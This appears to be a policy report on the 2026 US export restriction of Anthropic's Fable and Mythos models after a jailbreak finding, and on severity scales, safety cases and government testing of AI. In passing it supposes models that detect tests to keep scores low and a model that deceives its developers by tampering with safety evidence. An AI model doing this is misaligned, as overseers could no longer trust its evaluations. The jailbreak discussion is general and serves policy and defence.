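The government may have had another reason to act. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Such access would make an attack more likely. But Nolan notes that the evidence for the suspicion is unclear, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House hadn't raised it with the company.

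### How the models came back

On Monday 15 June, Anthropic's technical staff met at the Commerce Department with researchers from CAISI and staff of the National Cyber Director, but they didn't reach a deal that day. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and to its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies got access this way. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. Fable stayed restricted until 30 June, when Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and it returned the next day.

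By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The figure applies only to that technique. At a 1% failure rate, someone who tried 100 times would still have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, if each attempt were independent. Anthropic said that whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, so nobody outside the company can weigh this drawback against the benefit. The benefit may be small, because Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which according to Anthropic could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. For the tasks in Amazon's report, the classifier may have done more to end the dispute than to protect networks.

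CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Its researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic, which didn't describe the tests or say when CAISI ran them. If Anthropic's account is accurate, one part of the government thought highly of safeguards that another part believed users could remove. Both could be right, since a strong safeguard can still have a gap. But officials needed to know how much damage someone could do through the gap, and they couldn't learn that from general praise for the safeguards.

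Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help test them. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks, share the fixes for testing, and provide computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary industry standard, and began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

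These promises should get information to officials sooner. They don't settle what kind of finding would lead the government to restrict a model again.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its rules cover software and technical information as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

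BIS can impose new controls through a public rulemaking, which takes time. It can also use an "is informed" letter to notify one company privately that it now needs a licence. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

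The main objection is that people who use Fable never receive the model. They send a prompt and get an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote access to cloud software isn't an export as long as the user receives no technology or source code. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would let BIS control remote access, which suggests lawmakers thought it couldn't already. The letter also covered foreigners from every country, which made it far broader than the military intelligence rule it cited.

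The government has some arguments on its side. A rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Access may therefore give away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument weak. The deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests that a dangerous answer from the model could itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build or use a controlled item. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any such answers. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence of the models' offensive abilities lends some support to the concern about foreign military intelligence.

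No court has decided whether the order exceeded the government's authority. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that it did. The company dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

Export law was also poorly suited to what officials wanted. They had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, but the law they used could only restrict foreign access. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew Anthropic would have to cut off everyone to comply. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign researchers, who included some of the people best placed to fix the flaw.

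### From finding to decision

The public record is clearest about who found the flaw and how quickly officials acted. Amazon found it and the NSA reviewed it, as Digital Today also reports. The record is less clear about what the NSA confirmed. The agency reportedly replied that someone could remove the guardrails, which leaves open what that person could then do with Fable that they couldn't do with another model.

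Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave Congress a somewhat different account in July. He denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it was based on "our evaluation" of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When a member of Congress pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce. But WIRED reported that the NSA reviewed the flaw before the order, and its report mentioned CAISI only in connection with the talks afterwards. CAISI may have been involved earlier. It remains unknown which agency assessed the danger before Lutnick sent his letter, and whether anyone put the assessment in writing.

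The government's baseline is also unknown. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. The official was comparing whole models, whereas Anthropic compared what each model could do on the tasks in Amazon's report. On 18 June, four members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether other public models had the same capability and whether his department had evaluated them all by the same standard. They also asked for the technical evaluations behind the order (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

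Officials had no public threshold. The executive order of 2 June called for a classified one, but the order was only ten days old, and agencies had until August to set up the accompanying voluntary review of new models. "Mythos level" describes how capable a model is, not how serious a weakness in its safeguards has to be before the government will restrict it.

It was just as hard to tell what would end the restriction. Sacks said Anthropic had to fix the jailbreak. According to Transformer, another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Herrera and Nolan cite reports that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass. Anthropic could fix a known flaw, but it couldn't secure the government's systems, and many experts say nobody knows how to build a model that can't be jailbroken.

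The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. The company says it had 90 minutes' notice, only verbal evidence and a letter with no details. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a senior White House official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". These accounts are compatible, because officials could have pleaded for hours without explaining the danger. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Amazon had already told Anthropic about the flaw, and the administration had threatened the company with export controls a couple of weeks earlier over foreign access to Mythos.

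The order received little independent review. Kessler confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed it and said the law didn't require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally take part in decisions on export licences. The order had no expiry date, and when Lutnick relaxed it on 26 June, he reserved the right to change the terms again.

### Proposed remedies, and the case for speed and secrecy

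The Atlantic Council piece proposes that Commerce publish its criteria for restricting a model already in use. The criteria would cover which capabilities trigger a review, how serious a flaw must be to count as an emergency, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. CAISI would evaluate models, and BIS could restrict one only after CAISI issued a written finding. For an emergency order, the government would have to produce a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to committees in both houses of Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. Congress would need to put most of this into law, because a later administration could easily undo an executive measure.

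Published criteria would probably have made the biggest difference in June, because Anthropic and the government could then have argued about whether Amazon's finding met them. Notice within 48 hours would have put the evidence before Congress by 14 June. The 30-day limit would have stopped officials from holding out indefinitely for better terms, though it wouldn't have ended this restriction sooner, since Commerce lifted it after 18 days.

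The requirement of "ongoing" harm looks too strict, because officials who learned of a dangerous jailbreak would have to wait until somebody used it. Requiring a finding that serious harm was likely would let the government act in time and still give Congress and the company something to challenge.

The best argument for moving fast is that the flaw might have been as bad as Sacks said. Hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, and any delay would have given attackers more time to find the same bypass. A public notice period would have given them a reason to hurry, and publishing the evidence could have revealed the method or exposed an intelligence source. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) opposes the controls but accepts that a Mythos-class model with failed guardrails could give a hostile actor real advantages against fragile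 financial and infrastructure systems. The Atlantic Council piece also concedes that some technical details of the threshold may have to stay classified.

This justifies acting before a full review, but it's a weaker reason for skipping the review afterwards. The government can show a classified finding to a congressional committee without helping attackers. Keeping the details from Anthropic is harder to defend, because the company needed them to fix the flaw.

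A mistaken shutdown also does harm. Defenders lost the use of both models for more than two weeks, and politicians in France and Britain took the episode as a warning against relying on American AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that it pushed foreign customers towards Chinese open-weight models, and point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day. The timing is weak evidence for this, because Z.ai must have started building the model before the shutdown and, by Graylin and Rosenwasser's own figures, Chinese models had been gaining users since late 2024.

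The shutdown could also leave officials with less information about the next flaw. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government. Kessler expects the opposite, since companies now know that BIS can restrict their models if they don't follow the voluntary review process. But Anthropic says it had worked with officials before releasing Fable, and the shutdown still happened.

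## What methods turn a risk finding into a decision rule?

On 10 June 2026, two days before the US government forced Fable offline, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave federal agencies a rule for deciding which software flaws to patch first. A patch's priority depends on four factors: whether outsiders can reach the affected system, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage they could do (CISA, 2026). If all four indicate high risk, the agency has three days to patch the flaw, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports that agencies can leave some low-risk flaws until the system's next major upgrade.

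Two officials who agree on those facts should set the same deadline, and an inspector can check whether it was met. Officials who deal with frontier models have less definite methods. A developer can commit in advance to apply a safeguard when a model reaches a given level of capability. Someone can grade how serious a finding is, or write an argument that a system is safe, which an official then accepts or rejects. An agency can also put its own uses of AI through its ordinary risk procedure.

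### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to apply a stated safeguard if a model can do some dangerous thing. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the world's leading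 specialists, who may number only in the hundreds.

Anthropic's own experts compare test results with the threshold and write up the risk. The tests range from quick biology quizzes to slow laboratory trials. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. At the lower threshold, the resulting safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the model. At the higher threshold, Anthropic will extend the safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers on how to detect the most worrying threats early.

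No government official takes part in this process, so a minister who is told that a model is below a threshold is getting the developer's judgment.

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. The company already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

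When Anthropic (2026) introduced the third version of its policy in February, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high, because knowing biology is only part of making a weapon. Laboratory trials come closer to the real task, but Anthropic found their results ambiguous too, and more powerful models are available by the time a trial ends. A threshold gives early warning only if models improve in small enough steps for a test to catch one just below it. If ability jumps between one model and the next, the first warning may come after a model has already crossed the threshold. The company could still refuse to release that model, but it would have to protect it from theft without having prepared to do so.

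In practice, Anthropic's rule so far has been to add the safeguards unless it can show that the model is safely below the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle a poor test as long as the safeguards are affordable. Anthropic says the safeguards it switched on in May 2025 were affordable, but later ones may not be. It cites the think tank RAND, which considers the highest of its security levels for AI models "currently not possible".

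A developer can also rewrite both halves of its commitment. In March 2025, Anthropic's higher threshold concerned help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The company has changed the wording since, most recently in May 2026, about six months before it assessed Mythos 5.2. It said the new wording reflects the threat better, which may be true, and it records such changes in a public log.

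The "then" half has changed more. In May 2025, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". The current policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the industry should do. For the higher biology threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the model. It does not promise to meet that standard alone, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

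GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also says the effect of Anthropic's change depends on how the company implements it and how other companies react. But an official who had counted on the old promise now needs a plan for what to do if a model crosses the threshold and the industry-wide safeguards don't exist.

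The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets stricter rules for acting on a risk finding. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter must divide each major risk into tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. It must also explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin because testers may have underestimated the model or its abilities may improve after the test.

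If the risk isn't acceptable, or soon won't be, the developer has to reduce it before proceeding. This can mean adding safeguards, restricting the model, keeping it off the market or recalling it. The developer then assesses the risk again.

The weak point is that each developer proposes its own tiers and its own standard for acceptable risk. One company's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) covers the four risks that the code requires every signatory to assess: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two companies can assess the same four risks and still respond differently to the same test result.

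### Grading a jailbreak

Amazon's finding in June concerned a gap in a model's safeguards, so a capability threshold would not have helped much. Officials also could not sensibly have withdrawn every model with such a gap. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Since every model will have some jailbreaks, officials need a way to tell minor ones from serious ones.

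In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Its levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. The level depends on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools can do the same | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
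| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI models does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

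Whoever grades the jailbreak starts with capability gain. If that is zero, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise, the grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which can then be raised but not lowered. The grader might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has uncovered a serious new flaw in widely used software, will take a long time to fix, or becomes worse in combination with other known problems. The draft doesn't specify who makes the final decision if a developer and a government disagree.

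Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic's examples include a CJS-4 rating for a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack, and a CJS-0 rating for a jailbreak that produces a harmless database attack from a common tutorial.

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on what attackers can already do with other tools. Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging program that a huge number of other programs use, became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken an AI model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because attackers would have had a way into systems all over the world. If somebody uses a jailbreak to find the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero, because every scanner detects it.

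This makes sense for one old flaw, which most organisations have had years to patch, but it works less well for a general ability. Suppose five companies release models that will all help an amateur break into a hospital network. A jailbreak that gets the same help from a sixth model scores zero, although hospitals are in much more danger than before the first five came out. The scale can help an official decide whether to withdraw the sixth model, but not whether the danger from all six is tolerable.

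Anthropic's scaling policy partly addresses this problem with requirements that the jailbreak scale lacks. If the industry's overall risk is high and the company justifies going ahead mainly on the grounds that its own models add little to it, the company must publish an analysis of its competitors. The decision also needs approval from the board and from an independent trust that helps oversee the company.

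Anthropic has not published a CJS level for Amazon's finding, but we can infer one from each side's account. The two sides disagreed mostly about one axis, capability gain. According to Anthropic, weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, which would make the capability gain zero and the finding CJS-0. If the bypass instead gave users Mythos-level help with hacking, as officials seem to have feared, the capability gain would be near the maximum and the level probably CJS-3 or CJS-4.

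The other axes would have mattered only if the capability gain were above zero. According to an account quoted in Willison (2026), the prompts in Amazon's report worked because they were ordinary defensive requests, and no one could remove the capability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. This suggests a high score for ease of weaponization. It may also be a reason to raise the level, since the problem would be hard to fix.

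Even with an agreed level, officials would still have had to decide what to do. Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly it responds, and promises immediate countermeasures against the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. But it hasn't attached any government action to a level. Officials could, for instance, give a company a week to fix a CJS-3 jailbreak and reserve emergency orders for CJS-4.

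The arithmetic is also open to question, because Anthropic has offered no evidence that a point for being public increases the danger as much as a point for expert-level help. Suppose each axis has a maximum of 4, as capability gain does. A secret technique that takes months to master but gives expert-level help with several kinds of attack might score 4 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 6, while a well-known trick that gives novices a little help might score 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11. That ranking could be right. If each point multiplies the danger by the same amount, adding points is the correct way to combine them, just as adding logarithms multiplies the underlying numbers.

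*Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, uses a formula to give a jailbreak up to 10 points. A technique that works on every company's models earns 4 points for this, and the rest depend on how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the answers are. The formula doesn't compare those answers with what attackers could already do, whereas under Anthropic's draft that comparison decides whether a jailbreak gets any score.

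Experience in software security shows the danger of relying on a severity score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10, and US agencies used it for years to set patching deadlines. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The score didn't reflect whether attackers were using a flaw or could reach the affected system, and CISA's June directive replaced it with factors such as these. The jailbreak scale similarly leaves out where a model is used and what it can do. A technique that is a nuisance on a customer-service chatbot could be a disaster on a model that can change a company's live systems by itself.

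Anthropic drafted the scale with other AI companies, and by its own account the finding that got its model shut down would score zero. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale will lack credibility if the companies it applies to own it, and favours an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing its own AI scoring system. The author is a founding member of the OWASP project, so he isn't neutral either. But a government could deal with much of the problem by having its own testers score capability gain.

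### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write them for regulators, who accept them, reject them or send them back with questions.

Anthropic's public statements about Fable contain the pieces of a simple one. The main claim would be that releasing Fable gives attackers no more help than they could get from other available models. Four smaller claims would support it:

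1. When a user makes a dangerous request, a classifier blocks it and passes it to a weaker model.
2. Testers spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.
3. The narrow jailbreaks that people do find only unlock help that weaker models also give.
4. Anthropic can block new jailbreaks before attackers do much with them.

Amazon's finding bears mainly on the third claim. An official who had this argument could have asked Anthropic for evidence on that claim alone. If the evidence was poor, she would have had a specific reason to reject the case, and Anthropic would have known what it had to show to get the model back.

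Anthropic has moved towards this method. It now considers fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for future models and recommends that developers make "a strong argument" instead. Its May 2025 safeguards report already took roughly this form, setting out who might misuse its models, which safeguards would stop them, how well those safeguards had worked in tests, and whether they were sufficient overall.

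A developer's argument that its model is safe has to change as the model becomes more capable. For example, the developer may at first be able to argue that the model isn't capable of seriously sabotaging the company's work. Once that is no longer plausible, the developer will probably need to show that it limits what the model can access and monitors what the model does, and provide evidence that the model isn't inclined to deceive people.

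The EU code similarly requires a developer to send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies why a model's risks are acceptable and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These conditions may be the most useful part for an official, who can watch for them and reopen her decision if one occurs.

The value of a safety case depends on who reviews it, because the developer wants approval and knows much more about the system than the reviewer does. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) examined the loss of a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared the aircraft's safety case assumed that a plane with decades of service must be safe, and missed the danger that destroyed it.

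Anthropic expects that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind these arguments. A model that deceives its developers could then tamper with the evidence about itself.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's own argument is good enough. Outside experts have to review it only if a model can automate AI research and the public version of the argument leaves out important information. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, but they can't block a release. The company thinks third parties should ultimately judge whether developers' arguments are adequate.

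### One use of AI through the UK toolkit

In September, the UK government published the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) for officials deciding whether their own department should use an AI system. It includes questions for finding risks, scales for scoring them and a workbook for recording what the team decides.

Suppose a department wants an AI system to read applications for emergency housing payments and put the most urgent ones first. (The case and its figures are invented, but the steps and scales come from the toolkit.) An AI governance officer leads a team of caseworkers, technical and security staff, and lawyers. They work through questions in nine categories, from finance to fairness. One question is whether the system performs as intended when given unexpected data. A caseworker points out that people in the worst trouble often send short, confused letters, so the system might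 rank an urgent application at the bottom of the list.

The team then scores the likelihood and impact of this risk from 1 to 5. In a pilot, the system misplaced at least one urgent application in 30% of weeks, so likelihood scores 3, which covers probabilities between 20% and 50%. The applicants waited an extra two days, so impact scores 5, or "catastrophic", which covers any delay of more than 24 hours. Multiplying the two scores gives a risk score of 15 out of 25.

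Next, the team compares the risk with the department's risk appetite, which senior leaders set at one of five levels from "averse" to "eager". This department is "cautious" about harm to people, so it accepts a project only if there is "little chance" of a significant effect on anyone's wellbeing, the benefits outweigh the risk, and the department takes steps to reduce the risk. A 30% chance each week is too high to count as "little chance".

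The team can drop the project to avoid the risk, limit the risk, transfer it to somebody better placed to manage it, or accept it. They choose to limit it by having a caseworker look through the low-ranked applications every afternoon. If she finds more than two serious mistakes in a week, staff will go back to sorting by hand. The team expects this to cut the probability to 15%, which scores 2, and the longest delay to under eight hours, which scores 3, giving a new score of 6.

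Finally, the team records the risk, the treatment and an owner in the workbook. The head of the casework unit would be a good owner because she can switch the system off. She should have the team reassess the risk when the supplier updates the model.

The procedure produces a decision, a person responsible for it and a condition for reversing it, which is more than the US government made public in June. But the scores are crude. Losses of £1.1 million and £100 million both count as catastrophic. A 4% chance of losing £100 million scores 5 (1 for likelihood × 5 for severity), and so does a 90% chance of losing £5,000 (5 × 1), so a team that ranked its risks by score would treat them as equally important. The average loss is £4 million in the first case and £4,500 in the second.

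The toolkit's sample appetite levels are also in words, so the team has to decide for itself whether a score of 6 means "little chance". Departments can replace the samples, and the toolkit advises them to set measurable levels. Without measurable levels, a department has no rule for turning its score into a decision.

Some suggested treatments could make a score look better without protecting anyone. One way to transfer the risk of poor accuracy is to tell users that they rely on the system's output at their own risk. In the housing example, this would make caseworkers responsible for the mistakes, but applicants would wait just as long.

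### Is a flawed rule better than none?

The main objection to all these methods is that fixed rules look more precise than they are, and that people will learn to game them. To illustrate the first problem, suppose a hospital network decides to isolate its unsupported scanners if a model breaks into AISI's simulated company network in at least half of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30% would trigger the rule by chance about 15% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would fail to trigger it about 17% of the time. Running 50 attempts would reduce those error rates to less than 1% and about 6%, but the extra tests would cost money, and the choice of "half" would still be arbitrary.

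Gaming is harder to measure, but it could happen in several ways. A developer could report one broad jailbreak as several narrow ones so that each gets a low score for breadth. A project team that wants to go ahead could estimate a probability at 19% instead of 21% to stay in a lower band. An official who has already decided to restrict a model could use her discretion to raise its jailbreak to CJS-4. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, which might keep their scores below a threshold.

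Officials who have no written rule face the same problems as those who have one, and can hide them more easily. In June, the US government did not publish its view of how much the bypass added or the standard behind that view, so Anthropic and Congress could not tell whether they disagreed with the facts or with the standard. Anthropic concedes that any way of scoring jailbreaks will be imperfect, but argues that a common scale would at least let companies and governments tell each other roughly how serious a finding is. The company has an obvious interest in predictable treatment, but its argument is right and applies equally to a scale that a government writes.

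A good rule would leave room for judgement, because no one can list every danger in advance. Anthropic's draft allows judgement only to raise the score. That suits decisions like patching, where doing too little is usually the worse mistake, but it works less well for withdrawing a model, because defenders lose a useful tool if the score is too high. It would be better to let officials raise or lower the score, provided they give written reasons and the developer can't lower it.

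The history of CVSS offers evidence for both critics and defenders of fixed rules. Agencies relied on a misleading number for years, as the critics would expect. But because the scores were public, researchers could compare them with what attackers did and show that they were a poor guide. CISA eventually replaced them. The same mistake would have been much harder to find in thousands of unrecorded judgements.

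## How well can governments test AI models themselves?

A government needs its own testers to score the capability gain from a jailbreak or check whether a model has crossed a threshold, unless it is willing to take the developer's word. The United States has CAISI and Britain has AISI. In the European Union, the Commission's AI Office supervises developers and pays outside experts to help it test. The American and British testers can now compare models' hacking abilities within weeks of a release, but they know much less about how far a model would help a real attacker. CAISI has also had little money and no permanent head.

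### What a test involves

Testers first need access to the model. They can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, as CAISI did with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, but for a closed model they depend on the developer. Ideally, the developer provides the model before release, with and without its safeguards.

Governments also need tasks to test the models on. A good task resembles something a real attacker does, has a result that a computer can check, and hasn't leaked into the model's training data. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Testers record how far the model gets with each one, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the target. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3 that NIST published in July, the Chinese model never reached the last stage, while the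 most capable models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. Kimi K3 still scored 32%, rather than zero, because the benchmark gives credit for earlier stages.

Scores also depend on the software that testers put around the model and how long they let it work. CAISI's scores on one popular programming test tend to be lower than other testers', probably for this reason. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide for testers, CAISI wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

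Testers judge whether a result matters by comparing it with what people can do. Often they just ask experts how long a task would take. Recruiting people to attempt the task with and without the model gives much better evidence but takes months.

Some tests also need secure computers, because a realistic task about weapons or unpatched software would be dangerous if it leaked. People have to read the transcripts too. The Institute for Progress (IFP) notes that evaluators read through hundreds of pages of a model's output to check whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was flawed.

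A government that wants to run more tests mostly has to hire more people, because the computing is often cheap. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, the testers allowed Kimi K3 up to 100 million tokens (short chunks of text) per attempt. Even at the highest price DeepSeek charges for V4 Pro, $3.48 per million tokens, ten attempts of that length would cost less than $3,500. Leading American models cost more, but IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year.

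### What CAISI has tested and published

In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it announced the three new agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*.

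Under the new agreements, the government can test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements* reports that evaluators from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of agencies working on AI and national security. CAISI needs their help because it is a small centre in a standards agency and can't keep its own specialists in nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens. The tests take place in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

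CAISI publishes little of its testing work. NIST's list of CAISI publications has four assessments of particular models from 2026, and all four models are Chinese: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. CAISI has also tested American models, including Fable 5, but the list has no 2026 report on an American model.

The government may have intended this. In a letter to the White House on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and asked the White House to let it publish where possible. Three of the four assessments came out after that letter, so the Associated Press overstated the change when it reported in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). If officials did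 give such an order, it may have covered only American models, which would fit the list.

An official who relies on the published reports can learn how far Chinese models trail the best American ones, but little about whether the American model her agency uses has weak safeguards.

### Leadership and money

Chris Fall, the director who announced the May agreements, resigned in July after three months in the job (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The centre still had no permanent leader in November.

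By then it was also unclear who was in charge of its staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

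CAISI had about $15 million to spend in the 2026 financial year, according to IFP. This was a $10 million appropriation plus half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The total would pay for about 43 technical staff at $350,000 each, leaving nothing for computing or outside contracts.

IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. Developing tests and standards would take $24.6 million, running tests and monitoring the field $13.7 million, sharing findings and working with industry and other countries $10.2 million, and bringing experts into government $3.5 million. The other $32 million would cover support staff, overheads, contractors and computing. A limited version for $26 million could run core tests on new American and foreign models, including tests for weapons, hacking and hidden backdoors. The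 president has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, but IFP points out that officials drew up the request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out.

IFP wants the government to spend more on CAISI, and it based its figures partly on conversations with organisations that evaluate AI, some of which might win the contracts. The Action Plan's tasks are also only recommendations, so CAISI isn't legally obliged to do them all. But developing and running tests and standards accounts for about three quarters of the direct costs. IFP estimates that a centre that did only this work would still need about $60 million, four times what CAISI has.

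### Britain and the European Union

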